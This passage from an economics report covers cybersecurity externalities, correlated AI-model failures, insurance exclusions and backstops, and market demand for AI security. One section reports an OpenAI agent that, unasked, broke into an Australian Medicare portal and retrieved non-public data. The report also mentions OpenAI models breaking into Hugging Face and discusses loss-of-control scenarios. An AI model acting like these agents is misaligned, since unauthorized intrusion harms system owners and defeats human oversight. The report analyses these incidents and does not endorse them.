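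The ceiling depends on returns diminishing smoothly. Some defenses can only be bought whole, and a firm can reasonably spend $1 million on one that removes an expected loss of $1.2 million, which is 83% of the loss. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and public assets from their model. They also hold the probability of an attack fixed, so attackers in the model don't study a firm's defenses or move to an easier target.

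### When defense moves the attack elsewhere

Attackers who adapt reduce the value of a defense. Bono defines the adversarial discount as the share of a defense's effectiveness that is lost as the attacker invests in AI. Writing *b* for the probability of a breach, his model is

*b* = *b*₀*h* / [*b*₀*h* + (1 − *b*₀)(1 + *δds*)].

*b*₀ is the probability before either side uses AI. *h* measures how much AI strengthens the attack and equals 1 without AI. *d* is the defender's investment in AI, *s* scales the effect of that investment, and *δ* is the effectiveness the investment retains, which falls as the attacker invests.

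If *b*₀ is 20%, a defender that raises *δds* to 3 while the attacker does nothing cuts the probability to about 6%. If the attacker then doubles *h*, the probability rises to 11%. If the attacker's investment also halves *δ* (an adversarial discount of 50%), the probability rises to 17%, and most of the defender's gain is lost. An attacker gains more from weakening defenses when there are more of them, so the defender's spending gives the attacker a reason to invest. These numbers are illustrative, and Bono doesn't estimate the discount from real attacks.

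Defenders can use AI to attack their own systems and fix the weaknesses they find. Bono expects this to shrink the discount but not remove it, because attackers can adapt at once, while defenders have to make changes without disrupting their systems.

Bono's argument that firms can overspend rests on the diversion externality, the harm a firm does by sending attackers to others. For example, suppose a criminal group has time for one attack, which will cost its victim $1 million. The group picks the less protected of two firms, or chooses at random if they are equally protected. Each firm can spend $300,000 on defenses that make it a harder target but wouldn't stop an attack.

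With no spending, each firm expects to lose $500,000. Either firm can avoid the attack by spending $300,000, but the other then expects to lose the full $1 million and does better by spending the same amount. Both then spend $300,000 and still face an even chance of attack, so each has an expected cost of $800,000. Defenses that also blocked some attacks would lower that cost, but they would have to block 60% of them for the firms to do as well as they would with no spending.

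Diversion can still help where breaches also spread between firms. Heal and Kunreuther considered attackers who shift toward unprotected targets. Each firm that protects itself then raises the danger to unprotected firms, giving them a stronger reason to follow. This makes it easier to tip a network from no protection to full protection. So although diversion is wasteful when firms are only competing not to be the victim, it is helpful when it pushes a careless supplier to close a route into everyone else's systems.

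Bono's second claim is that firms spend too little on shared detection, which combines warning signs from many organizations to reveal attacks that none of them could recognize alone. Together, the two claims imply that society could improve security without spending more by moving money from private defenses to shared detection.

The second claim has weaker support than the first because it rests on an analogy with a single organization. The overspending claim has some basis in earlier models of attackers who choose targets, including one by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues that Bono draws on. Bono hasn't derived either claim from a formal model with many defenders. A security vendor with thousands of customers can also combine their signals and charge for the result, which should reduce any shortfall.

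Shared detection also has a technical limit. When attackers compromise a supplier's software, its customers install the malicious code themselves in a routine update. Bono notes that combining signals can't prevent this first step and helps only when the attackers start using their access. AI may make other attacks easier to detect, because an AI-run attack that moves through email, cloud accounts and laptops leaves related traces in each. A defender who can connect those traces can make such complex attacks unprofitable, but a government's hackers pursuing a valuable target would probably switch to a simpler method.

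### When many firms rely on the same AI model

Firms that build their AI agents on the same model can all fail together, while firms that use different software tend to fail at different times. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) analyzes this danger for the financial system. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, though the views are their own.

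The average number of failures can hide the risk that many banks fail at once. If 100 banks each have an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, about one fails in a typical year and the others can absorb its business. If the 1% is instead the chance that a flaw in a model they all use makes them fail, the average is the same, but all 100 banks fail together about once in 100 years and none fail in the other years. Adding more banks that use the same model doesn't reduce this risk.

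Nagaraj and Lee find that firms connected by contagion spend too little on prevention when each decides for itself. Each firm's shortfall is proportional to its systemic reach, meaning how far harm that starts there can spread. This resembles the two-firm case with protection at 250, except that the firms causing the most contagion have the largest shortfall. A uniform requirement would therefore be too low for the most connected firms or too high for the rest.

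In their analysis, prevention covers only steps taken before anything goes wrong, such as removing a coding agent's access to a live database. Monitoring can catch harm that builds up gradually, but it comes too late for a payment or deletion that is immediate and irreversible. A compulsory delay before such an action becomes final counts as prevention, because it gives the firm time to intervene. Restrictions like these make an agent less useful to the firm that adopts them, while some of the benefit goes to other firms that the harm would have spread to.

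Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative parameters and have not fitted their model to data from actual deployments. The model supports a prediction about which firms will spend too little, but not an estimate of the shortfall.

Bono's conclusion that firms overspend and Nagaraj and Lee's that they underspend can both be right, because they describe different attacks. A criminal who has time for only a few victims will avoid well-defended firms, which moves the harm to others. A flaw that spreads through a shared model or supplier harms more firms if any one of them is careless. A bank may face both kinds of attack, and could overspend on making itself a harder target than its rivals while underspending on containing its own AI agents.

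### What AI changes in the models

Cheaper protection helps most when it moves a firm across a threshold. In Kunreuther and Heal's two-firm example, cutting the price of protection from 250 to 210 changes nothing, because each firm still prefers to go without. At 190, the firms need only coordination rather than enforcement. At 170, both buy protection without any policy.

Best-shot protection can improve abruptly as well. Suppose a patch costs $20,000 to develop and its largest user values it at $12,000. Nobody pays, even if thousands of smaller users would each gain a little. If AI cuts the cost to $8,000, the largest user pays for the patch alone and everyone else gets it free. If several users value the patch at more than $8,000, it may be delayed while each waits for another to pay.

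In the weakest-link case, the common level of protection depends on the cost to the participant least willing to pay, so a lower average cost may achieve nothing. AI tools that halve a large bank's security bill don't help if a small supplier on the same network has nobody to run them. The tools raise the common level of protection only if they also make it cheaper for the supplier to install updates and recover when an update goes wrong.

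Stronger attacks have two opposing effects in the two-firm example. If AI raises the direct risk from 0.2 to 0.3, each firm will pay up to 270 for protection even with an unprotected neighbor, so both buy it at 250 and the underinvestment problem is solved. But AI may also help an intruder move between firms. If the contagion risk also rises from 0.1 to 0.3, a firm with an unprotected neighbor will pay only 210. Both firms could then go unprotected again, and each would expect to lose 510, compared with 280 at the original risks.

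Greater correlation among attacks has a similar effect. A criminal who finds a flaw in a widely used AI model can exploit it against every firm that relies on the model, so the possible reward grows with the number of users while the cost of finding the flaw may not. Nagaraj and Lee show that under these conditions a larger group of users is a more attractive target. They propose limiting dependence on any single model before a failure occurs. This conflicts with the savings from sharing one good defensive system, since a flaw in that system would expose all its users at once.

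Small organizations lose some of the safety that came from not being worth an attacker's time. Suppose a criminal could collect $5,000 from a small clinic and would succeed once in twenty attempts, for an average of $250 per attempt. Attacking the clinic would lose money if each attempt cost $429 but make money if it cost $168. Those were the median costs of a successful run for the older and newer OpenAI models in the AISI test. They exclude a criminal's other expenses, so an attack would have to bring in more than these amounts to be profitable. Even so, cheaper attacks can sharply raise the clinic's risk without any change in its own systems.

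The clinic's demand for protection should rise too. With the spending function used earlier for Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm whose expected loss is below $100,000 does best to spend nothing. As attacks become more likely, more small firms will have expected losses above $100,000 and start to buy protection.

Cheap attacks also weaken the case that firms overspend on defense. In the example with one criminal group and two firms, defenses had to block 60% of attacks to be worth their cost to the pair, because much of the spending only moved the attack from one firm to the other. If AI lets the group attack both firms, defending one no longer diverts the attack to the other. Each firm then faces a loss of $1 million, and the same $300,000 spent on defense pays for itself once it blocks 30% of attacks.

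## Losses too large or too rare for private buyers

Gordon and Loeb left catastrophic losses out of their model of security spending. Such losses can weaken demand for protection even when nobody free rides. A firm can cause more damage than it could pay for, and insurers may refuse to cover a loss that would hit all their customers at once. Few buyers pay for a defense against something that has never happened, and some expect the government to rescue them if it does.

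### When a firm can't pay for the harm it causes

Suppose a firm worth $25 million runs AI agents that could cause $500 million of losses to other people. A $2 million precaution would cut the chance of that loss by five percentage points, which saves society $25 million in expectation. Even if the courts would hold the firm liable for every dollar, it wouldn't buy the precaution. It can't lose more than the $25 million it owns, so cutting the risk by five points saves it at most $1.25 million in expectation.

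A party is "judgment proof" if it can't pay in full what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modeled how this affects behavior. Let *x* be the cost of the care a firm takes, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, *L* the victims' loss and *y* the firm's assets. The best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. A risk-neutral firm that owns less than *L* and is liable however careful it was minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. The less it owns, the less care it takes, and below some level of assets it takes none. It may also take up an activity it should avoid altogether. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

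The problem is smaller if the firm is liable only when it was negligent. Suppose the $2 million precaution lowers the chance of the loss from 10% to 5%, and the courts treat it as sufficient care. A firm that takes the precaution owes nothing even if the accident happens, so it will spend the $2 million to avoid a 10% chance of losing $25 million, an expected cost of $2.5 million. If the chance fell from 6% to 1% instead, the firm would avoid only $1.5 million in expected liability and would not buy the precaution. A negligence rule also requires courts to decide what counts as sufficient care, which is difficult for a new technology.

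Insurance could supply the money the firm lacks, but the firm has little reason to buy it. If a 5% chance of the $500 million loss remains, full cover at a fair price would cost $25 million, which is everything the firm owns. About 95% of that premium would pay for losses the victims would otherwise bear. A government could make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that this may keep firms with few assets out of useful activities.

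Insurance can also make a firm less careful unless the insurer can observe the firm's precautions and set the premium accordingly. An insurer can verify fairly easily that a company's AI agents have no access to a live database, but it would find it much harder to judge how thoroughly the company tested those agents.

A single customer facing the whole $500 million loss could solve the problem by paying the $2 million itself, but only if it knew about the danger beforehand and had a way to get the firm to act.

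### Losses that strike every policyholder at once

Insurers do best with many losses that happen at different times, but firms that rely on the same AI model can all fail together, like the banks in the earlier example. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. Claims average $100 million a year. Annual claims almost never exceed $130 million if the losses are independent, but if a single shared flaw causes them all, the insurer pays $10 billion about one year in a hundred.

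To keep its promise, the insurer needs access to nearly $10 billion at all times. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, this adds about $500 million to the annual cost. Each firm would have to pay roughly $60,000 to insure against an expected loss of $10,000, and many would decline.

Insurers would reduce the danger by covering clients that use different AI models, but perhaps by less than they hope. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents that respond to each other can fail together even without sharing a flaw if they defer to one another more under stress.

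An insurer can also exclude the loss from its policies. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London, a specialist insurance market, has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function.

Standard exclusions for AI are newer. *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reports that ISO, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, made its generative AI exclusions available in January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, which cover a business against claims by other people. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising from generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for personal and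 advertising injury, and the third applies to physical harm from a firm's products and completed work.

In July, Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, but that their use might not be clear until policies came up for renewal. By September the wording was on thousands of policies (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*), which is still few in a country with millions of businesses.

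Most insurers' policies don't mention AI, so a firm may not learn whether it is covered until it makes a claim, as Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. John Doyle, who heads the insurance broker Marsh, said blanket AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). ISO's exclusions for general liability policies don't show that insurers have stopped covering AI-driven hacking, because a firm whose own network goes down would normally claim on a cyber policy.

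Insurance exclusions can raise or lower spending on defense. A firm that loses coverage but can pay for the damage itself has more reason to prevent it. But an insurer that still covers the damage may offer lower premiums to clients that restrict their AI agents, and excluding the loss removes its reason to do so. If the firm can't pay, the exclusion mainly leaves its victims with less compensation.

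### Terrorism insurance as a model for a public backstop

A public backstop is a government promise to pay part of the losses that insurers can't absorb. The main US example covers terrorism. Standard commercial policies covered terrorism before the September 2001 attacks, as Hemenway (2026) recounts in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*. Insurers began to exclude it after the attacks, and Congress created the backstop in 2002.

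The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover. After a large attack, each insurer first pays claims equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance included in the act, and the government pays 80% of the rest. For example, an insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in claims would pay $300 million, and the government would pay $400 million.

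The program expires at the end of 2027. The House and the Senate have both approved seven-year extensions, but in late September 2026 the bills still differed on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). Senator Elizabeth Warren backed renewal but raised cyber losses and nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks as unfinished business (Recamara, 2026, *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished business*). *The hidden coverage gaps behind America's terrorism backstop* (Snape, 2026) warns that cyberterrorism could leave policyholders exposed even with the program in place.

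The program would probably not cover most harm from AI, because it applies to acts that people commit to coerce the public or the government. A ransomware attack carried out only for money falls outside that definition, and a network break-in by an AI agent that no one told to do it probably does too. A backstop for cyber losses would therefore need broader terms or a separate law. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office recommended that federal agencies assess whether catastrophic cyberattacks call for a federal insurance response.

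Terrorism is also an easier risk to share than cyberattacks, because a bomb destroys property in one place, while a flaw in widely used software can affect policyholders everywhere on the same day. The terrorism program charges insurers nothing in advance. A cyber backstop on the same terms would make cover easier to find but give insurers less reason to insist on better defenses against the largest losses.

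### Defenses that nobody has needed yet

Suppose a company could spend $30 million on a tool to stop a kind of attack that nobody has yet carried out. Attackers have a 10% chance of developing the attack while the tool is still useful. Customers will pay $200 million for the tool if that happens and nothing otherwise. The expected revenue is $20 million, so the company doesn't build it. If having the tool ready would prevent $5 billion in losses when the attack came, society gives up an expected benefit of $500 million.

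Customers might pay much less than the tool is worth because competitors would quickly copy it or a government would cap its price in an emergency. The rarity of attacks alone doesn't prevent the investment. If the company expected $400 million in sales after an attack, its expected revenue would be $40 million, and an investor with many such projects could reasonably fund this one.

Customers could pay for a defense before the threat appears, but they have trouble deciding how much to spend. A security manager can use last year's breaches to justify a budget but has no record of losses from an attack that has never happened. Insurers, who would normally price the risk, have no claims data either. Vaccine developers face a similar problem, which governments can reduce by promising to buy a vaccine before anyone has developed it.

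### Expecting a rescue

Private buyers may turn down a worthwhile defense if they expect the government to cover part of their losses. Suppose a hospital faces a 5% chance of a $10 million loss from a cyberattack and could eliminate that risk for $300,000. The defense prevents an expected loss of $500,000, so the hospital should buy it. But if the hospital expects the government to cover 60% of the damage, the defense is worth only $200,000 to it, and it declines.

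The government can't easily solve this by announcing that it won't help, because it will probably pay anyway if an attack puts patients at risk, and the hospital knows it. Buchanan called this problem the Samaritan's dilemma.

Similar expectations could develop around a large AI provider. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that the government could lose some of its power over AI companies if one of them became too big to fail. Shareholders who expected a rescue to protect their investment would have less reason to pay for precautions, but they would have as much to lose as before if the government kept only the service running and let their investment fail. CNAS presents a too-big-to-fail AI company as a future possibility, so the paper is weaker evidence of a shortfall today than the insurance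 exclusions are.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending, without the safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then ran instructions on the Medicare portal's server without a password and retrieved both public and non-public data.

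OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of agent runs. On September 10, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

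The government bore most of the visible burden. Services Australia's security staff worked for days, including overnight, to confirm the flaw and strengthen the portal. The government also set up a taskforce and ordered a review. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). He did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law.

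The breach is a clear example of an externality, but not of the judgment-proof problem, since OpenAI could easily have paid for damage on this scale. Services Australia could have protected its portal better, and benefited from learning about a flaw that a criminal might have found instead. But it had no way to buy closer monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents, and didn't know it needed any.

### Who would pay to prevent a loss of control?

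In a loss of control, people can no longer correct or stop misaligned AI systems. The Medicare breach was far smaller, but it involved an agent doing something its operators had not asked for.

Customers will pay for some protection against this. CNAS expects businesses and governments to demand safer AI because they tend to be risk-averse. A bank that wants to keep an agent from deleting its records may buy controls that would also help contain a more dangerous system. CNAS expects weaker pressure from consumers, who often can't judge how safe a product is and don't bear all the harm it causes. When an AI company uses a model internally, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, there may be no outside customer to demand safety.

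The main reply is that AI companies and governments have strong reasons of their own to pay for precautions. A company that caused a disaster could lose its customers and its freedom to operate, and its executives would have to live with the consequences. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and a precaution would cut the chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Even if the company considers only its own value, it should be willing to pay up to $500 million, but the precaution is worth $20 billion to society, 40 times as much.

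Reputation doesn't remove this limit. The company's market value already includes the profits it expects from keeping its customers' trust, so its shareholders can't lose more than the $500 billion. Reputation matters most for smaller incidents, where lost business can cost a company far more than the damage itself. Executives also care about their own lives and families, which the company's value doesn't include, but their own company's caution doesn't protect them from a catastrophe that a competitor causes.

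A company also has to notice an incident before concern for its reputation can motivate a response. In the Medicare case, OpenAI found the breach through its own review and reported it, which is some evidence for the reply. But it reported the breach at least 29 days after documenting it. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI didn't notice until well after the threat was over and the FBI had been alerted.

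Governments can use taxes to pay for defenses that no company would fund, and they have a strategic interest in AI that they can control. CNAS points out that they also want to stay ahead of rival countries, which can make safety a lower priority. Even a minor incident can change a government's priorities. In response to one, Australia plans to create a safety regulator that can impose significant penalties, and it intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Minor incidents can create demand for defenses only if they come before a large one and somebody reports them.

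Private buyers have the strongest motive to pay for defenses that are also useful every day. Limiting what an AI agent can access reduces the risk of an embarrassing breach this year as well as a catastrophe later. A system for finding and shutting down copies of a model that had spread to other companies' servers would be much harder to sell, because it might go unused for decades.

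## Whether private demand for AI security is already enough

Security products that are useful every day sell well. According to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026), CrowdStrike, whose software monitors customers' computers for intruders, added $419 million in annual subscriptions in the three months to October 2026, 58% more than in the same quarter of 2025. If firms buy this much protection for themselves, outsiders may already be getting most of what they need as a by-product.

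*Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?* (Dourado, 2012), a Mercatus Center working paper, makes the fullest case for this view. Dourado defines a market failure as a trade that doesn't happen even though it would make someone better off and nobody worse off. Because nobody can observe a trade that doesn't happen, analysts have to infer the failure, and he argues that an externality alone isn't enough evidence to do so. He claims that the evidence of a shortfall is weak and that any shortfall is much smaller than it looks, though he doesn't claim that private owners of critical infrastructure spend enough.

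### Benefits that outsiders get anyway

For Dourado, the total benefit to outsiders matters less than what they would gain from the next dollar of defense. He takes this distinction from James Buchanan and William Craig Stubblebine, who in 1962 separated marginal externalities from inframarginal ones, which arise only from units the buyer would purchase anyway. Suppose a firm can add security in steps that cost $100,000 each:

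| Step | Saves the firm | Saves outsiders | Does the firm buy it? | Is it worth buying for society? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop intruders from taking over its servers | $400,000 | $500,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor the network at night | $200,000 | $100,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Encrypt its product designs | $110,000 | $0 | Yes | Yes |
| Keep a second set of backups | $60,000 | $0 | No | No |

The firm stops after three steps, which is also the best stopping point for society. Outsiders get $600,000 of free protection, and a subsidy would only pay for backups that cost more than they save. Offsetting Behaviours' *Inducing failure* (2012), a blog post by an economics lecturer, applies the same reasoning to home computers. Most people install security software to protect themselves, which already keeps their machines from sending spam to others.

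The conclusion depends on the zero in the last row. If the backups also saved outsiders $50,000, society would lose $10,000 when the firm declined them. Dourado accepts this but says a small externality at the margin justifies at most a small intervention, however much outsiders gained from the earlier steps. If the backups saved outsiders $500,000, society would lose $460,000. The firm's security budget would be $300,000 in all three cases.

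Further security spending is likely to keep helping outsiders when a single breach would harm both them and the firm, because anything that makes the breach less likely helps both. The earlier example based on Gordon and Loeb's model involved this kind of breach, and the company's last dollar of spending still saved outsiders $5. Dourado's argument applies best when the later security steps protect something only the firm cares about, such as its product designs.

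The argument also requires that firms can buy security in small steps. Dourado concedes in a footnote that an all-or-nothing choice can produce a market failure even when the externality is inframarginal. Replacing a hospital's old records system and hiring a water utility's first security engineer are both all-or-nothing choices.

### Bargains, platforms and informal rules

Outsiders who would gain from the next step may be able to pay for it. For 20 years, economists used beekeeping as a textbook example of market failure because they thought beekeepers earned nothing for pollinating orchards. In 1973, Steven Cheung found that apple farmers routinely paid them. Dourado draws on Ronald Coase's argument that people will strike such bargains if their rights are clear and the cost of reaching a deal is low.

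The cost of negotiating depends heavily on how many people share the benefit. In the first example of this report, outsiders had $3 million at stake and needed to contribute $400,000. If those outsiders are ten firms and each agreement costs $20,000 to negotiate, the total is $200,000, much less than the $2.6 million society would gain, although each firm would still prefer to let the others pay. If the same $3 million is spread over 10,000 people, each has only $300 at stake and none would spend $500 on a lawyer. A bank can therefore write security terms into its contract with a payroll supplier, but the people whose data the supplier holds can't realistically negotiate their own.

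A platform can replace many of these bargains. If 100 firms each made an agreement with every other, they would need 4,950 contracts, but they would need only 99 if one firm dealt with all the rest. Dourado's historical example is the lighthouse. Coase found that private builders constructed most of Britain's new lighthouses in the seventeenth century, although economists had long thought only governments would provide them because passing ships couldn't be made to pay. In Dourado's account, a harbor could profit from a lighthouse because more ships would dock there and pay its fees.

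A cloud provider is in a similar position to the harbor. Suppose a defense costs it $20 million and is worth $50 to each of its million customers. The provider will buy the defense if it can earn at least $20 more from each customer, which is only 40% of the benefit. If it can earn only $15 more, it won't buy the defense, and society misses out on a net benefit of $30 million.

Providers earn less from good security when customers can't tell it from bad. Healey, Kaplan and McNeill (2025) point out in *Understanding Cyber Market Failures*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, that even a company's security chief has no easy way to judge whether a product is secure. Buyers then choose on price, and makers leave out protection that nobody will pay extra for.

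Providers also have little reason to consider harm to people who aren't their customers. Dourado compares an internet provider to a bar owner who decides whether to allow smoking. He reasons that if a provider lets customers with infected computers stay online, its customers probably prefer this to the higher prices that stricter rules would bring. But unlike smoke, which stays in the bar, infected computers can attack websites anywhere.

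Dourado replies that the targets may be able to protect themselves more cheaply. In 2008 a Georgian newspaper flooded with hostile traffic from Russia moved to Blogger, which runs on Google's servers and could handle the load. A hospital has no equally cheap way to protect itself when intruders get in through a supplier.

Firms that deal with each other for years can also enforce good behavior without contracts. Internet providers' security staff know one another, act on each other's complaints and can block a provider that ignores them. The earlier two-firm example shows why repetition matters. Each firm paid 250 a year for protection, and could save 50 by dropping it while its neighbor stayed protected. If the neighbor responds by dropping its own protection for good, the first firm then pays 280 a year instead of 250. Ignoring interest, the first firm loses money on average by dropping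 protection if the relationship has more than a 62.5% chance of continuing each year.

The threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. Internet providers can see attack traffic arriving from a careless rival, but a manufacturer usually can't tell that a supplier has left a server unpatched.

### What the spending figures measure

Company results are firmer evidence of private demand than market forecasts. CrowdStrike's rival Palo Alto Networks also reported rapid growth in November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palo Alto Networks Q1 2027* (2026). Software Strategies Blog compiled the latest results of 17 listed security vendors and compared them with a whole-market forecast by the research firm Gartner. Gartner (2026) has also estimated spending on products that protect firms' own AI systems.

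| Measure | Amount | Growth in a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's annual subscriptions, October 2026 | $6.26 billion | 27% | Company filing, summarized by secwatch.observer |
| Palo Alto Networks' latest quarterly revenue | $3.44 billion | 39% | Company results, reported by 24/7 Wall St. |
| Quarterly revenue of 17 listed vendors | Not totaled | 17.3% (median) | Company results, compiled by Software Strategies Blog |
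| All information security spending, 2026 | $247.5 billion | 12.7% | Gartner forecast, reported by Software Strategies Blog |
| Products that secure firms' own AI, 2026 | $2.8 billion | 83% | Forecast by Gartner |

The growth is real, but the best-known vendors' figures overstate it. Palo Alto Networks had recently bought another security company, CyberArk, which probably accounts for part of its increase. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike's new subscriptions came largely from customers consolidating their security on its products. Customers who drop another vendor's tool to do this increase CrowdStrike's sales more than their own protection.

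It is also unclear how much of the boom is a response to AI-driven attacks. CrowdStrike (2026) called the quarter that ended in April "the Mythos moment", after Anthropic's model, and reported that new subscriptions had risen 32%. But CrowdStrike (2025) had reported a 73% rise for the quarter that ended in October 2025, months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That earlier rise was probably in part a recovery from the company's 2024 outage.

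Forecasts for the whole market have moved much less than vendors' sales. Gartner (2025) expected the world to spend $213 billion on information security in 2025. The same forecast put 2026 at $240 billion, according to itvarnews' *Gartner forecasts worldwide end user spending on information security* (2025). The current forecast of $247.5 billion is only about 3% higher, despite large advances in AI hacking since then, and changes in exchange rates may explain some of the difference.

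"AI security" has no settled definition, and spending on it in 2026 is about $3 billion or well over $20 billion depending on which one is used. The $2.8 billion in the table covers products that control or protect a firm's own AI, which is about 1% of all security spending. 24/7 Wall St. reported that CrowdStrike's product for securing AI agents passed $100 million in annual subscriptions in its first year, but that is less than 2% of the company's total. Software Strategies Blog describes a Gartner forecast for a much broader category, "AI-amplified" security, which grows from $10 billion in 2024 to $204 billion in 2030.

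Investors are mostly backing products that individual customers will pay for. Gartner describes a wave of startups that protect companies' AI applications or control how employees use AI, and expects larger vendors to buy many of them. Takeover prices are a poor guide to how much protection improves. CrowdStrike agreed to pay $43.9 billion in stock for Zscaler, another security company, but the deal mainly changes who owns products that customers already use.

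None of these figures distinguishes spending that protects only the buyer from spending that also protects others. Extra backups and encrypted product designs mainly help the firm that pays for them. Monitoring can also help outsiders if it stops intruders from using a firm's servers to reach its customers. Limits on AI agents that can act on other companies' systems can help outsiders too. Gartner divides the market into software, services and network security, so a backup tool and a tool that stops infected outgoing email could both count as software.

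Sales of security tools can even rise because shared protection is missing. Suppose 100 firms use a library with a flaw that a $20,000 patch would remove. If nobody writes the patch and each firm pays $5,000 for a tool that blocks attacks on the flaw, security spending rises by $500,000. The patch would have protected everyone for 4% of that amount. Nikesh Arora, who runs Palo Alto Networks, told investors that so many flaws come to light each day that "it's impossible for enterprises to patch them", according to MarketWatch's *Palo Alto Networks' stock gets a fresh AI-fueled boost from earnings* (2026). Arora has a financial interest in this claim, but if he is right, part of the demand for his company's product comes from a failure to fix software earlier.

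### Why security budgets grow with a firm's own AI

A firm that uses more AI has more to protect, so its security budget can grow even if outside threats stay the same. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI, *α*, and how much to spend on security, *d*. An attack succeeds with probability *α*/(*α* + *d*) and costs the firm *λαθ*. Here *θ* is the capability of the AI and *λ* measures how severe a breach is for the firm, which depends on how well it can contain the damage. For a given deployment, the firm minimizes

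*λα*²*θ*/(*α* + *d*) + *d*,

so its best security spending is

*d* = *α*(√(*λθ*) − 1),

or nothing if *λθ* is 1 or less. Doubling deployment doubles the security budget, and more capable AI requires more security for each unit deployed.

The firm also chooses how much AI to deploy. Its gain from AI before security costs is (*θ* + *μ*)*α* − *α*²/2, where *μ* measures how ready the organization is to use AI. With *λ* at 2 and *μ* at 3, raising capability from 2 to 8 raises the best deployment from 2 to 4 and the best security spending from 2 to 12. The units are arbitrary, but the sixfold increase in spending comes entirely from the firm's own decision to use more capable AI. A firm that uses more capable AI needs more security, so its higher spending doesn't show that the wider environment has become safer.

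Better AI can also lead a firm to deploy less of it. With the same *λ* and *μ*, raising capability from 0.5 to 2 cuts the best deployment from 2.5 to 2, while security spending rises from 0 to 2. Choi calls this a deployment paradox. It arises because Choi assumes that more capable AI gets broader access to the firm's data and systems, so a breach does more damage. Firms can weaken that link by giving an agent only the access its task requires, but in a Cloud Security Alliance survey that Choi cites, 74% of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than the agents needed.

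The firm in the model counts only its own losses. Choi accounts for outsiders by raising *λ* to include their losses from a breach. Suppose this raises *λ* from 2 to 3 when capability is 8. If the firm keeps deployment at 4, its security spending should rise from 12 to about 16. But society would do better still if the firm cut deployment to about 2.2, where it would need to spend only about 8.6 on security. A firm that spends a lot on security may therefore impose more risk on others than one that uses AI more cautiously and spends less.

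The model leaves out shared code. In it, each firm's spending reduces the chance of a breach in its own systems but does nothing for other firms that run the same library. The model can explain a boom in products such as CrowdStrike's, but it gives no reason to expect more money for the maintainers of shared code.

### Organizations that expected nobody to attack

Dourado wrote in 2012 that critics had named few worthwhile precautions that firms were failing to take. He thought firms were more likely held back by not knowing what else would work than by having no reason to spend. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes a large group of "trailing-edge organizations" that rely on old software, have few security staff and neglect even well-known precautions. It cites a UK government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates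 within two weeks, 40% used two-factor login and 19% had trained any staff in security in the previous year.

These figures weaken Dourado's claim but don't refute it. A small shop whose phones and cloud software update automatically may not need a written policy, and the survey doesn't show that each missing precaution would have saved more than it cost.

The breach of the credit reporting company Equifax is stronger evidence that ignorance is not the explanation. Before the breach, an internal audit had found eight deficiencies in the company's patching and recommended automated tools and a full inventory of its systems. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, an open-source tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. Equifax's staff patched most of their systems within days but missed one old application. In May attackers broke in through that application and stole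 records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice the intrusion.

Equifax also had a strong private incentive, since it later had to pay at least $380 million to compensate consumers. Its failure looks more like poor management than free riding, and a subsidy might not have fixed it. Murphy and Stone think AI could help with this kind of mistake by automatically keeping an inventory of every machine and its software, so that patching doesn't depend on employees' memory.

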